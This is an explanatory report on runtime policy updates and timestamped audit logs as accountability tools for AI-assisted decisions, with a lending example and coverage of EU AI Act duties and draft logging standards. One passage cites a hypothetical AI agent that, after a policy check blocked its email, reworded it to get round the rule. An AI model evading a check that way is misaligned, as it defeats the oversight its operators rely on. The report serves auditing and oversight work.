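# Runtime policy updates and timestamped audit logs as accountability mechanisms for AI-assisted decisions

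## What runtime policy updates and audit logs do

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims need checking, which patients need care first and which job applicants reach an interview. These decisions depend on the software's output and on settings that people choose, such as the minimum score or which cases staff must review. Staff can often change these settings while the system is running, which may alter the outcome of every later case.

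A *runtime policy update* changes the rules a system follows while it is in use, without rebuilding or retraining it. An *audit log* is a time-ordered record of what the system and the people around it did, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. With both in place, someone can find out which rule applied to a disputed outcome, even months later, who set that rule and who, if anyone, looked at the case. The ability to link an outcome to the inputs, model, settings and people that produced it is called *traceability*.

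### From a score to a decision

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes a model's output from the decision. The ICO's *Definitions*, guidance now under review, describes an output as a prediction (such as that an applicant will not default), a recommendation or a classification, and the decision as the action that follows. The term "AI-assisted decision" applies whether an organisation lets the output take effect with no person involved or has a person weigh it along with other information before acting. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft out for consultation, treats a decision as solely automated when it involves no *meaningful* human participation, so a decision can be solely automated even if a person is nominally involved.

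A rule usually turns a model's output into a decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, treats estimating the chance of rain as a statistical problem and choosing whether to take an umbrella as a decision problem. It compares two classifiers that produce identical probabilities but different labels, because one flags a case when the probability exceeds 0.5 and the other, tuned to an insurance company's costs and benefits, when it exceeds roughly 0.02. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* adds that a person chooses this threshold and that training does not set it. In the glossary's example, a patient's score stays at 0.95, but the diagnosis changes from positive to negative as the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.97 over a year.

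A threshold is the simplest kind of *governance parameter*, which is any setting that limits or directs what an AI system may do. Other examples are a permission to query a database and a rule that sends all large claims to a person. An organisation typically has many governance parameters, and a *policy version* is one identified, unchangeable state of all of them. Changing any parameter creates a new version and leaves the old one on file.

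The difference from retraining is easiest to see in symbols. Let $m(x)$ be the score that a model gives to application $x$, and $c(t)$ the cut-off in force at time $t$. The system approves when

$$m(x) \ge c(t).$$

When engineers retrain the model $m$, they fit it to data again. Any applicant's score may change, and nobody knows by how much until they run the new model. A runtime policy update that replaces the cut-off $c$ leaves every score the same and changes the outcome only for cases that fall between the old and new cut-offs.

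So an update has a more predictable effect than retraining, but it is easier to miss because the model's version number stays the same when the cut-off moves. An organisation that carefully tracks its models can still have no record that its decisions changed. Existing engineering tools do not reliably provide that record. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that tools for tracking model development log datasets, code versions and performance figures in detail, but often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

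### A lending example

In an invented example, a lender handles 9,600 loan applications in an eight-hour day, an average of one every three seconds. A model scores each application. The system automatically approves scores of 680 or more and sends the rest to a loan officer, who decides. At 14:02:00 an operator raises the cut-off to 700 without changing the model. From then on, applicants who score from 680 to 699, whom the system would have approved before the change, have to wait for a loan officer.

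The *operator* has authority to change governance parameters or to intervene in the system's work. The loan officer is a *reviewer*, who examines an individual case and accepts, changes or rejects what the system proposes. An *override* occurs when a reviewer replaces the system's output with another decision. An *intervention* is any human act that affects a case or the system, including the change at 14:02:00 and every override. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots and other AI systems that act physically, allows people to approve actions beforehand, approve only the risky ones, pause or stop the system, take direct control, or inspect the result afterwards.

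An override touches one applicant. A policy update touches every later applicant in the affected range, none of whom the operator has seen.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition, which researchers on algorithmic systems have since adopted, is narrower than common usage, where "accountability" often means openness or good conduct.

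Under Bovens's definition, a lender that publishes statistics about its approvals is transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the figures. A lender that explains its decisions only when it suits them is not accountable either, because the definition requires a formal or informal obligation to explain. The part about consequences is the most contested. Some scholars consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting wrongs put right.

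The lending example involves more than one such relationship. The operator answers to a manager or a risk committee inside the firm. The lender as a whole answers to outside forums such as courts, and the law determines which forums can demand what. A rejected applicant who can only send a complaint to a mailbox is not yet a forum in Bovens's sense, but may be able to bring the case before one. The ICO says that introducing an AI system should not reduce accountability, and that people who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should get one from those accountable for the system.

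None of this works well if nobody can establish what happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate three ideas that often run together:

- *Accountability* is the goal: an auditor can tell whether the system broke any of the rules set for it and, if so, who or what was responsible.
- *Auditability* is a property of the system. It generates and keeps enough trustworthy evidence, and makes it available, for an auditor to settle both points.
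- *Auditing* is the activity of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

They write about AI agents, systems built on language models that take actions such as sending messages or issuing payments, but the distinction applies equally to credit scores. If a lender commissions an audit of a system that is not auditable, the auditors will finish without an answer.

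Nian and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability as the ability to reach a verdict from evidence. It is less certain on Bovens's definition, because a court can question an operator who kept no records, disbelieve the operator and rule against the lender. That is a sort of accountability, but the judgement rests on memory and credibility and may fall on the wrong person. Good evidence also doesn't create a forum, since a lender could keep flawless records and answer to nobody.

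### What makes a log an audit log

Almost all software keeps logs. Engineers use them to find faults and record whatever helps with that. An entry reading "configuration reloaded" at 14:02:00 may be enough for an engineer, but an investigator handling a complaint can't learn anything about the cut-off from it.

The terms *audit log* and *audit trail* have no settled definitions. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one definition of *audit log* requires only a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. Many ordinary logs would meet that definition. One definition of *audit trail* is stricter and requires a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the activities surrounding or leading to a specific operation, from its beginning to its result. The stricter definition is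 the one that matters for disputed decisions, whichever term an organisation uses.

The two kinds of record differ partly in content. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows that a query took place but omits what the agent asked for and what came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In another of their examples, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and that the agent then changed the text and obtained a person's approval. Without those details, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the rule.

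The other part is the set of obligations around the record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for large systems of AI agents, treats logs as outputs of an implementation and audit records as evidence. It requires rules for how long to keep an audit record, who may read it, how to protect it from alteration and who is accountable for it. Protection usually means making the record *tamper-evident*, so that later changes or deletions can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. If the system overwrites an engineer's log every thirty days and any administrator can edit it, the log may be poor evidence even if it contains every relevant fact.

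Software can record only some of these facts automatically. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which applies Bovens's model to record-keeping about algorithms, distinguishes passive measures, which record events automatically, from active ones, which need a person to type something in. Passive measures can capture the new cut-off and the time of the change, but someone has to enter the operator's reason for raising the cut-off or a loan officer's reason for turning an applicant down. Those people may not want to take part. In their survey of 100 practitioners, Chappidi and colleagues found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping that their organisations had imposed. They argue more generally that people reorganise their work around what is recorded, so an audit log can improve or worsen the conduct it records.

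### Why each record needs the other

An audit log does not prevent a bad decision. An opinion article published in 2026 by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that proof comes only after the fact, so an organisation also needs the power to constrain or stop a system before the damage occurs. Runtime policy updates are one form of that power. However, they can change a live system's rules in seconds, so someone could change the rules without anyone noticing, and logging the updates guards against that.

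The log has to record policy changes as well as decisions. Suppose the lender records each applicant's score, the time and the outcome, but keeps no history of the cut-off. Months later, an auditor finds that an application with a score of 690 went to a loan officer. That was correct if the cut-off was 700 at the time and an error if it was 680, but the auditor can't tell which applied. Nian and colleagues formalize this problem. They allow three verdicts when someone checks a rule against a record: comply, violate and undecidable. If the record never includes a fact that the rule depends on, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log contains. They call this result "not deep", and it follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that one missing field can make millions of complete-looking entries useless for a particular question.

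An investigator might try to infer the cut-off from the decisions themselves. If applications arrive every three seconds and automatic approvals at scores around 690 stop soon after 14:02, that would suggest the threshold had moved. The investigator could then estimate the time of the change and a range of possible values, but could not tell who made it or whether it was authorised, a software fault or tampering. If a rule rarely applies, there may be too few cases to infer anything.

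Suppose instead that the lender keeps a full history of its settings but only daily totals of its decisions. It can prove that the operator raised the cut-off to 700 at 14:02:00, but it cannot identify which of the roughly 1,200 people who applied in the following hour scored from 680 to 699. If the change was a mistake, the lender does not know whose applications to review.

The remedy is to link the two histories. The *decision record*, meaning the log entry or linked entries for one AI-assisted decision, includes the policy version that applied. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a system for authorising AI agents' actions that works this way. The system treats the policy version and the time of evaluation as inputs to the decision, along with the content of the request. To check an old decision, it reruns the old request under the old policy, while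 new requests go through the current one. A policy update can then change later decisions without making earlier ones harder to check. The paper's benchmark consists of 60,000 synthetic cases, so it provides evidence that the design can work but little evidence of how often organisations manage it.

Ojewale and colleagues describe another hypothetical case, more complicated than the cut-offs, in which a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance and later hears from the underwriters that the recommended product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model the chatbot was using at the time, which standing instructions and text-generation settings were active, which groups of customers had access, and who had approved the setup. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration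 files and email threads.

Ojewale and colleagues caution that the record, even once the bank has assembled it, establishes the order of events but does not prove that one caused another. This matters little for the lender's cut-off, because anyone with the score and the policy version can repeat the comparison and see whether the rule alone explains the routing. But a language model may answer the same question differently under identical settings, so a change to the chatbot's instructions the week before the bad advice is only a possible cause for investigators to examine.

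## Find out which laws and standards require the records

Whether the lender must keep these linked histories, or would merely be wise to, depends on where it operates and what it uses AI for. The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026. Its logging and oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, access to public benefits and the assessment of a person's creditworthiness, so it covers the lender's scoring model. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product's safety.

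The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the lender bought its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built the system for its own use is both. The Act uses "operator" for any of these companies, as well as importers and distributors, rather than for an individual such as the person who raised the cut-off at 14:02:00.

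### What providers and deployers have to do

The provider meets Article 12 first, because it affects how engineers design the system. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the text of the record-keeping rule, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

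- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a *substantial modification* (roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose);
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale, under Article 72;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use, under Article 26(5).

Article 12 covers only what the system is able to record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep any logs under their control.

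Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For the lender, a loan officer needs a way to reject what the system proposes, and someone needs a way to pause automatic approvals. Article 14 does not require a record of anyone using these powers, and a year without overrides is consistent with its wording.

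Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the running system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and to pass relevant information back to the provider. The provider therefore strongly influences what the deployer monitors. If the software company's instructions omit the cut-off, a lender could follow them fully and still miss a change to it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

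Many lenders are financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, and under the Act they fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. A bank's existing supervisory regime may therefore matter more to its daily practice than Article 26(5). Employers and benefits offices do not have this alternative.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Much of this data originates with deployers. The software company cannot see how often the lender's loan officers disagree with its model unless the lender sends the figures or the contract gives the company access to them.

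### When the duties start

Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the rules for Annex III systems. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that deadline, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the amended rule, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The same dates apply to Articles 14 and 26.

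The amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. This probably makes little practical difference, because the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, and until they apply the duty covers no systems.

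Two qualifications could matter more, and the first concerns products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a new power for the Commission to limit specific duties, including Articles 12 and 14, where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, so a maker of AI-based medical equipment can't yet be sure that Article 12 will apply in full.

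The other qualification concerns systems already in use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from another law firm, mentions a grace period under Article 111. That article generally applies the rules to an existing high-risk system only once its design changes significantly. A lender that installs its system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore stay outside Article 12 for years. Relying on this to save money would be risky, because customers can dispute decisions throughout that time and nobody can create the missing records afterwards.

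### What Article 12 leaves out

Article 12 lists specific facts to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database of wanted people. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and which people verified the result. Article 12 has no comparable list for systems used in credit, hiring or benefits. A lender's log could note that a loan officer reviewed an application without identifying the officer, and this would not violate the article's wording.

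The EU AI Act also does not mention tamper evidence, so a log that any administrator can edit could still meet the requirement to record events automatically. The nearest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Article 15 probably does not cover the lender's own administrator quietly changing last month's entries, although that administrator is the more likely threat to the evidence in a dispute with a customer.

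Spanish guidance goes further than the Act. A record-keeping guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, lists integrity and authenticity among its principles for records, meaning that they should be complete, free of unauthorised changes and legitimately produced by the system itself. The guide also includes the identity of the user or system that logged an event among the usual contents of a record. It is not legally binding, but it shows what one supervisor regards as good practice, and a company would need to justify keeping an editable log.

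The larger gap is that Article 12 never mentions overrides or changes in settings. A duty to log them has to be inferred from the three purposes, and it follows most clearly for policy updates. Suppose a tenth of the lender's applicants score from 680 to 699. After 14:02:00, automatic approvals fall by about 120 an hour. Someone monitoring the system under Article 26(5) would notice the drop but could not establish its cause from the decisions alone. The update is therefore relevant to monitoring, and Article 12 requires the system to be able to record it. The update is also relevant to the first purpose, because nobody can judge whether a change is a substantial modification without knowing that it happened.

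Article 72 is the main basis for recording overrides. It requires the provider to evaluate whether its system still meets the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy and effective human oversight. Reviewers' responses to the system's proposals are some of the best evidence on both. If loan officers still approve nearly everyone who scores from 680 to 699, the new cut-off may be too strict. If they never override a proposal, they may have stopped checking them. A provider that cannot count overrides has little basis for claiming that its oversight measures work.

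This is a good argument, but a provider could dispute parts of it. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which leaves room for judgement. Loan officers may also enter their decisions in the lender's own case-management software, and it is debatable whether that counts as part of the AI system. Even if it does, automatic logging would not capture a typed explanation. The argument seems stronger for policy updates, because the cut-off is normally inside the system and changes to it are easy to record. Courts are unlikely to settle the question before the duties apply.

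### What the draft standards add

Standards could settle some of these points sooner. Following a technical standard is voluntary, but certain European standards carry a legal benefit called *presumption of conformity*. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, which becomes *harmonised* once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The provider no longer has to prove separately that its logs are adequate, and anyone who disputes this needs evidence. A provider may instead demonstrate compliance in its own way, but this usually takes more work and carries more risk.

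There is no harmonised standard for logging yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, with the rest still in development. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

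Three drafts are relevant to logs and interventions. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two of them fit together. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical detail, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and adapts it to the AI Act. An annex maps the European text to the Act's requirements so that it can support a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

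ISO/IEC 24970 sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

- *Operation* covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- *Automated monitoring* covers the detection of bias, of inputs outside the system's intended range, and of *model drift*, a gradual change in how the model performs.
- *Human oversight* covers manual interventions and audits.

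The third group matters most here because it puts human acts in the same log as the machine's. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version on which national bodies voted between November 2025 and February 2026, gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry. The draft has no separate heading for policy updates, but it appears to cover them. It requires organisations to log events that "controllers" cause, subject to a judgement about risk. A controller is an authorised person or other outside agent who compares the system's output with what it should be and corrects it. An operator who raises the cut-off because too many risky loans are being approved fits that description quite well.

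The draft does less to make logs useful as evidence than it first appears. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, an organisation *shall* identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity of logs, but logging *can* include checks for tampering. Timestamps are recommended, and an organisation that uses them must make them accurate enough for the purpose. Much of the required content concerns faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, severity levels, retry attempts and recovery steps, plus user identities where privacy permits. These details would be more help to an engineer whose system crashed than to an applicant whose loan the system handled without error.

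The European draft has a section on events that indicate a potential substantial modification and another on events that help deployers monitor operation. These sections support the derivation from Article 12's purposes. The draft also has a clause on protecting logs. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

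That is a much narrower aim than explaining one disputed decision. The lender's logs could show that the system ran as sold all afternoon without showing why a particular applicant had to wait or who decided the case. The definition is also written only for authorities and providers, not for the applicant or a court. If the final standard keeps this wording, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity with logs that don't resolve an individual dispute. An organisation that expects complaints should therefore treat the standard as a minimum.

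CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. That would leave six months before the Annex III duties begin, and the Commission would still have to publish the reference to the standard. Given the missed deadlines, a provider would be unwise to wait for the standard before designing its logs.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the British standards body, lists it as a draft for comment dated 30 July 2026. In December 2025, AESIA still listed prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, but by May 2026 its title covered only logging. The split puts the ability to override a system and the record of someone doing so in different parts of the standard, so a provider will have to read both to avoid building an override that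 isn't logged.

### Older and parallel rules

Some industries had rules on audit trails long before the AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced its rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. It applies to drug makers and other regulated companies that keep FDA-required records electronically. They must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record the date and time at which people create, change or delete a record. Under the rule, "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", and systems must make it possible to detect invalid or altered records. Electronic signatures must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

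Part 11, an FDA rule almost thirty years old, contains two requirements that Article 12 lacks, tamper evidence and named reviewers. If the lender's cut-off were a Part 11 record, the log would have to keep the old value of 680 alongside the new one. However, the audit-trail provision does not require a reason for the change, and it covers a record only if another FDA rule requires the company to keep it. The FDA has also enforced the provision less strictly than it is written. In 2003 it announced that it would use discretion, partly because companies found the rule costly to apply, though the underlying record-keeping rules remained in force.

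EU rules on algorithmic trading come closer to the lender's problem, because they deal with changes to a live automated system. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must keep records of every material change to its trading software, showing when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. If a firm wants to override its automatic checks and submit a blocked order, the risk-management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

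Those four facts about a change are a good model for any policy history, even outside finance. But the regulation depends on the words "material" and "software", and a trading firm could argue that changing a number in a settings file is neither material nor a change to software. Any organisation could make the same argument if its rules cover "system changes" without saying whether a change to a governance parameter counts.

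Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to preserve, for four years, data from automated systems that make or assist decisions about applicants and staff. This covers data that went into or came out of the system, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. A score cut-off would plausibly be covered as data used in applying the system. But the regulations mainly require employers to preserve data, whereas Article 12 governs how systems are designed, so an employer whose software never recorded the cut-off would have nothing to preserve.

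New laws in Asia also require records. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including loan screening and hiring. Businesses must arrange human supervision of these systems and keep documents that show what they have done to make them safe and reliable. This duty is more about documenting safeguards than individual events, so a company could comply and still be unable to reconstruct a single case. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to Article 12 because it requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical files and operating logs.

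ISO/IEC 42001 is a widely used voluntary standard that sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its use of AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). One of its controls is to decide when event logging should be on, at minimum while the AI system is in use. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, and a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not the harmonised standard on quality management. A certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and sales material may not make this clear.

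The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is looser still. It recommends that organisations monitor systems after deployment and have mechanisms for appeal, override, incident response and change management. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that does not behave as intended. Organisations can use the framework to check that someone has thought about each activity, but it does not prescribe a log format or a list of fields, so two companies could both follow it and keep very different evidence.

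### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who bears the duty | What to record | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; names of reviewers only for remote biometric identification | Yes, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | No express record; people must be able to override and stop the system | Yes, from the same dates |
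| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | No express log; monitoring results that the provider needs, and reports of risks and serious incidents | Yes, from the same dates; financial institutions may comply through their own governance rules |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Yes, in practice from the same dates |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Companies keeping electronic records under FDA rules | Date and time of each creation, change or deletion, with earlier values preserved | Yes, though the FDA uses discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provision |
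| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (EU) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Time, author, approver and nature of each material software change | Yes |
| California employment regulations | Employers | Data used in, produced by or used to customise an automated decision system | Yes, since October 2025 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Documents on safety and reliability measures | Yes, since January 2026 |
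| AI law (Vietnam) | Providers of high-risk AI | Technical files and operating logs | Yes, since March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | Organisations that adopt it | Events from operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | No |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Providers that adopt it | Events matched to the purposes of Article 12 | No; would give presumption of conformity once harmonised |
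| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Providers that adopt it | Subject is human oversight; the logging rules are in part 1 | No; still a draft for comment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | No, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that adopt it | No fixed list; covers monitoring, override and change management | No, unless a contract or another law requires it |

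## Decide which settings may change while the system runs

Before an AI system goes live, the organisation has to sort the system's settings by who may change them, because none of these rules does so. A simple scheme has three classes: changes an operator may make alone, changes that need a second person's approval, and changes that first need a new assessment, with fresh evidence that the system still meets the requirements it met at launch.

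The class should depend on what a change does, since a one-word edit to a language model's instructions can matter more than a week of engineering. The organisation needs to ask how many people the change reaches, how badly a mistake would hurt them, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether the change weakens a safeguard. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025), a conceptual framework, requires updates to be versioned and reversible. That is sensible, but harm is harder to undo than a change in settings. An operator who puts the cut-off back to 680 can't help an applicant who lost a flat while waiting for a loan officer.

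### Sort changes by their consequences

A setting's class can depend on how far it moves and in which direction, so the table classifies changes rather than settings. It uses the lender as the example.

| Setting | Operator alone | Second approval | New assessment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Small move within a permitted range | Move within the range that noticeably alters reviewers' workload | Move outside the range |
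| Permission | Withdraw access to a data source | Restore access, or add a source of a kind already assessed | Allow a new type of action, such as paying out a loan |
| Referral rule | Send a few suspicious cases to a reviewer | Change which cases reviewers normally see | End human review for a type of decision |
| Instructions to a language model | Restore an earlier approved version | Reword them, after tests on past cases | Give the model a new task, such as recommending refusals |
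| Logging | Record more technical detail | Record more personal data, or less technical detail | Stop recording events that the original assessment relied on |

Changes to referral rules deserve more caution than they usually get. If an operator added a rule that automatically refused anyone who scored below 500, those applicants would no longer get a decision from a loan officer, even though the model and the approval cut-off would stay the same.

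Instructions to a language model are hard to classify because they cannot be limited to a range as a number can. An operator can see that 685 is close to 680, but cannot tell from reading two versions of an instruction how differently the model will behave. If the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' documents for loan officers, asking for "the main concerns" instead of "the main points" could make every summary more negative. Someone has to run both versions on the same past cases and compare the results, so even a short edit should need a second approval.

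The log records changes to all the other settings, so an operator who can reduce logging without a second person's approval can also hide a change to the cut-off. That approval should come from someone whose own actions the log doesn't cover. The logging settings should still be changeable, because organisations discover new events that they need to record. CEN's draft logging standard includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

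### When a change makes a new system in law

For high-risk systems in the EU, the law partly determines which changes need a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines a substantial modification as a change that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

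The requirements cover human oversight, logging and accuracy, and the definition does not mention code or retraining, so a change of settings can qualify. Paul and Nandy (2026) seem to take a narrower view in the opening example of *Governance-as-Code*, a framework for automating checks under the Act. A company assesses a high-risk financial chatbot, and three weeks later rebuilds the index of documents that the chatbot searches. Its rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%. They say that this change does not qualify, because the model itself is unchanged. The wording of the definition makes that doubtful, since more than doubling the error rate could well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. Their later claim, that changes to prompts and document indexes do not *clearly* qualify, is easier to defend.

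*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a case closer to the lender's. A retailer's HR department buys a system that ranks job applicants, then uses the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These adjustments may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE leaves open whether they count as a substantial modification. The answer depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered. Assessing many possible settings takes the vendor more work at the start, but if it assesses only one configuration, its customers have to deal with the consequences of any adjustment.

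Those consequences could be considerable for a lender that bought its system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The software company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, that help expressly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where the new provider needs it. A lender that built its own system is already the provider, so its duties would not pass to anyone else.

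In either case, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, even if the lender keeps the system for its own use. However, CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

CERRE also finds that the Act does not directly require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The software company could still believe it was the provider, and the lender might not realise it had taken over that role. In a dispute, the history of policy versions might be the only evidence of when responsibility passed to the lender.

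The Commission has done little so far to clarify the threshold. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an official EU site, said that the Commission would develop guidance on various practical issues during the year. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the list, which includes guidelines on substantial modification. In June, CERRE still described these as forthcoming.

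Until the Commission completes its guidelines, the main official examples of a substantial modification are a change of operating system or software architecture. They appear in *Recital 128* of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, and AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* repeats both. Neither document helps much in setting a cut-off. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the Act's definition requires an actual effect. A cautious lender could use the recital's wording to decide which changes to examine and the definition to decide which ones require a new conformity assessment.

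The Commission has been more precise about general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as its provider only if the model changes significantly. The threshold is whether training the modified model takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a model's instructions involves no training, so it would not come near that threshold. But the lender could still have substantially modified the lending system it built around the model.

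### Approve a range in advance

The definition excludes changes that the provider planned for. A software company could therefore assess its scoring system with every cut-off from 660 to 690 and document the results, so that customers could change the cut-off within this range without triggering a new assessment. Article 43 has an express exception for predetermined changes, but it applies to systems that continue to learn after sale. The lender's model doesn't continue to learn, so the argument has to rest on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition. Those words are probably enough, though confirmation from the Commission would help.

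The FDA has developed this idea further for AI-based medical device software in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

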